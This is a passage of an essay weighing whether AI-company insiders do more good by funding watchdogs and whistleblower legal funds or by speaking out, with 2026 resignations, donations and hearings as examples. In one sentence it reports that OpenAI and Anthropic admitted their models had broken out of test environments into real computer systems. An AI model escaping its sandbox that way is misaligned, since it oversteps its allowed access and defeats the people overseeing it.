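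One reason may be that Coxon gave up stock to make his warning. Some people suspect that talk of extinction is a way to make AI products sound powerful, and Coxon insisted in his post that it was "not a marketing stunt". Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a critic like him is sincere. If half of sincere critics would give up stock to speak, but only a tenth of insincere ones would, then learning that he gave up his stock should raise the reader's estimate to 83%. This isn't evidence that he is right, since people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. An anonymous donor may give up far more money than Coxon did, but nobody can use the donation to judge that donor's sincerity.

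Two of his former colleagues then backed him publicly while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, described a pattern at AI companies that surveying outside researchers could not have revealed: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

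Within days, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all said AI development needed to slow down (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

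Coxon can't take credit for all of this. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Politicians and executives were probably ready to respond to somebody. Their response has also been mostly words. By early October, President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" and signed an agreement for the companies to take voluntary steps.

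On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, whose speaker had also invited Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Coxon said he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also attended and could not quantify the worst-case risk.

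One bill before the council would require third-party validation of some AI systems before anyone could deploy them in the city, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A frightening resignation letter may persuade a legislator to vote for such a bill, but she won't learn from it what the validators should check. When AVERI launched in January, Miles Brundage and more than 30 co-authors published a framework for these checks, Kahn reports. It has four levels, from limited outside testing to checks strict enough to support an international treaty. Insiders' donations help pay for this sort of work, which takes months and gets little attention until a legislature needs it.

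### The case for giving and keeping quiet

An employee who can give away $500,000 a year could pay for more than three people at PauseAI US or one at AVERI. She can donate every year but resign in protest only once. If she does resign, she can't count on an audience like Coxon's. Several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before him, and most soon dropped out of the news.

A worried employee who stays can also object to bad decisions before her employer makes them. OpenAI's staff complained about Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future while they still worked for him, and the second $25 million never arrived. If she resigns, she gives up that influence, and her replacement may be less worried.

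Giving is also legally safer than speaking out. California's main whistleblower law protects workers who report violations of the law, but not those who disclose a serious danger that breaks no law, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. SB 53 has since protected some disclosures about AI, but an engineer would need a lawyer to tell her whether hers qualified. A donation requires no disclosure. OpenAI's old exit agreement barred signers from doing anything that might damage the company's finances or reputation. That could arguably have covered funding its critics, but OpenAI would have struggled to trace a grant from a donor-advised fund (DAF).

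This argument is good for most employees, who know nothing about their company that would surprise the public, but much weaker for someone who knows something that would. If an engineer has seen her employer hide a failed safety test, three extra advocates at PauseAI US can't make up for her silence, because they will never find out about the test.

Money for watchdogs may also become less scarce as Anthropic's employees are freed to give away their stock. The number of people who have seen the inside of a frontier AI company and are willing to talk about it will not grow nearly as fast. By 2028 watchdogs might have plenty of staff but too little information, and an insider who had planned to give them another million dollars could help more by telling them what he or she knows about the company.

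She might not have to leave, either. Neel Nanda was working at Google DeepMind when he signed a 2024 open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI, and he still leads a team there. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs at Anthropic when they supported Coxon. But Anthropic tolerates this kind of warning and issues it itself. Its listing documents say that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times. An employee who revealed something her company wanted to hide could expect worse treatment.

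Some insiders avoid the choice by talking to journalists anonymously. AIWI found 16 such cases between March 2025 and February 2026. In one, a 200-page internal document showed that Meta's rules let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children, and 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies. A document like that is persuasive whoever leaks it, but an anonymous opinion about the risk of extinction would have persuaded hardly anyone.

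Employees who speak anonymously can still be identified, a risk that is much lower for donors who use a DAF. In another of AIWI's cases, OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages and email, then used it to work out which employees could have leaked information to the press.

### Insiders who have done both

Few people have both publicly criticised an AI company and put large sums of their own money into restraining the industry. The table includes some who did only one, for comparison.

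| Insider | What they said | What they gave or raised | Order | What speaking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Revealed the price of refusing OpenAI's exit agreement | No known gifts; runs a donor-funded group | Spoke, then raised money | Risked about $2 million, but kept it |
| Jan Leike | Criticised OpenAI's priorities on leaving | Over $24,000 to campaigns, plus gifts to super PACs | Spoke, then gave | Not public |
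| Daniel Ziegler | Co-organised the right-to-warn letter | $7,000 to a campaign and $790,000 to a super PAC | Spoke, then gave | No known cost |
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe | Criticised the industry in the press | $200,000 to a super PAC | Gave, then spoke | No known cost |
| Miles Brundage | Said AI companies write their own rules | Raised $7.5 million by AVERI's launch, partly from insiders | Left, then spoke and raised money | Not public |
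| Jacob Coxon | Accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" | No known gifts | Spoke | His unvested Anthropic stock |
| Insiders who fund AVERI | Unknown | Amounts undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, after expressing concern that it was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic and led its alignment science team until May 2026. Transformer found that he had given more than $24,000 to campaigns by the end of March 2026. The limit is $7,000 per candidate, so he gave to at least four. He has also donated to super PACs on both the Democratic and Republican sides of Public First's network and publicly criticised Leading the Future.

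Ziegler left OpenAI three years before he and Kokotajlo organised the right-to-warn letter in June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, six of them anonymously. Ziegler told CNN that it was hard for outsiders to judge how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments, given the commercial pressure to move fast. He now works at Anthropic, on a team that stress-tests the company's alignment work. He made his large political gifts two years after the letter.

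Both men spoke out before they donated, so their donations can't have been a way to avoid speaking in 2024. But each criticised a company he had already left, or was leaving, and gave while working for its main competitor. Their political gifts also put them on the same side as Anthropic's chief executive. To learn whether giving makes an insider quieter, we would want to know how freely they would criticise Anthropic, and we can't learn that from the letter or the donations.

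Cerón Uribe's case comes closer to testing whether giving replaces speaking out, because he gave first and still worked at OpenAI when he spoke. The gift didn't prevent his criticism, and may have led to it. But he chose to attach his name to the gift, so he may already have been willing to speak.

At AVERI, different people do the speaking and the paying. Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, can tell reporters from experience that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts, while the current AI company employees who help fund AVERI remain anonymous. Their money has helped an experienced critic speak for years instead of weeks, but if a few of them would otherwise have gone public, AVERI may also have kept some testimony from being heard. Outsiders can't check whether this happened because nobody outside AVERI knows who these donors are.

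Owning stock doesn't always keep people quiet. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that AI labs capture only a fraction of the economic value their models create, even though he couldn't yet sell the OpenAI stock that made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. His point was about business, though, and investors may have heard it before.

The table is not a representative sample of insiders, because donors who also speak out are easier to find. Suppose 100 employees fund watchdogs through DAFs and four of them also criticise their industry in public. If reporters write about those four and never learn of the other 96, every donor will appear to speak out, when only 4% do. Political filings reduce this problem because they also list donors who stay silent, but they omit people who give only to charities.

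The people in the table are unusual in other ways. Leike and Ziegler are experienced researchers whom several companies would gladly hire. All of the named critics were also worried about AI, which is probably why some of them both spoke out and donated.

### Paying for other people to speak

An insider who can't or won't speak can pay to make speaking easier for someone else. Fighting an employer's retaliation commonly costs $20,000 to $200,000 in legal fees, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, and whistleblowers' incomes tend to fall by 7% to 10%. Some do much worse. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but has not found another job.

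AIWI lists three organisations that offer free legal advice and grants to people who raise concerns about AI. LASST, a legal nonprofit, runs a fund that covers only legal costs, and only in the United States. Psst.org and The Signals Network work internationally and can also pay for security, mental health care and living expenses during a case. Psst.org also lets workers deposit their concerns confidentially so that it can match people who have seen the same thing, and they may then come forward together. AIWI's own Third Opinion service is for employees who aren't yet sure whether what they have seen is a problem and want to ask without revealing confidential information.

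Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have paid for at least some of this. If Psst.org spent all of the about $294,000 they committed to it in 2026 on legal fees for retaliation cases, it could cover fourteen cheap cases or one expensive one. AIWI describes the three funds' backers only as "passionate about the risks from AI". Some could be AI company employees giving through donor-advised funds (DAFs). A DAF can't pay a whistleblower's rent directly, but it can support a charity that does, if the charity decides whom to help.

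There is little public evidence of how much AI company employees have used these funds. AIWI's examples of people the organisations have helped are mostly from older technology companies, such as Peiter Zatko of Twitter and Mark MacGann of Uber. Kokotajlo and the other signers of the right-to-warn letter were represented for free by Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard professor who approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story. LASST's fund may also have stopped operating. AIWI's list, last updated in November 2025, includes it, but the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked it as inactive in April 2026.

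Of the six named whistleblowers AIWI has studied, three are known to have had legal support, and all six saw some change at the company they criticised. This is weak evidence that whistleblowing nearly always works, because AIWI published only 22 of the more than 70 cases it reviewed, and people tend to remember the whistleblowers who changed something.

None of these funds offers to replace lost stock, which for many employees is the largest cost of speaking out. A donor might pay an engineer's $200,000 legal bill, but she would still lose $4 million in stock. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, has proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports. Existing federal programmes pay 10% to 30%. Even at 30%, a fine would have to exceed $13 million to make up for $4 million of stock, and SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Someone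 like Coxon, who didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking any law, would receive nothing from a share of fines.

Donors could reimburse critics for the stock they give up. In a discussion of Kokotajlo's sacrifice, one person suggested rewarding those who give up equity to stay free to speak, and one well-off Anthropic employee could have covered his $2 million. But a critic who expects to get her money back gives up nothing, so her resignation no longer shows that she means what she says. In the earlier example, if insincere critics became as willing to resign as sincere ones, the reader's estimate would stay at 50%. That would matter less for a critic with documents, which people can check. For a critic whose only evidence is her own judgement, a donor who paid her legal bills but let her bear the loss of her stock would do more for her credibility than one who also reimbursed her for the stock.
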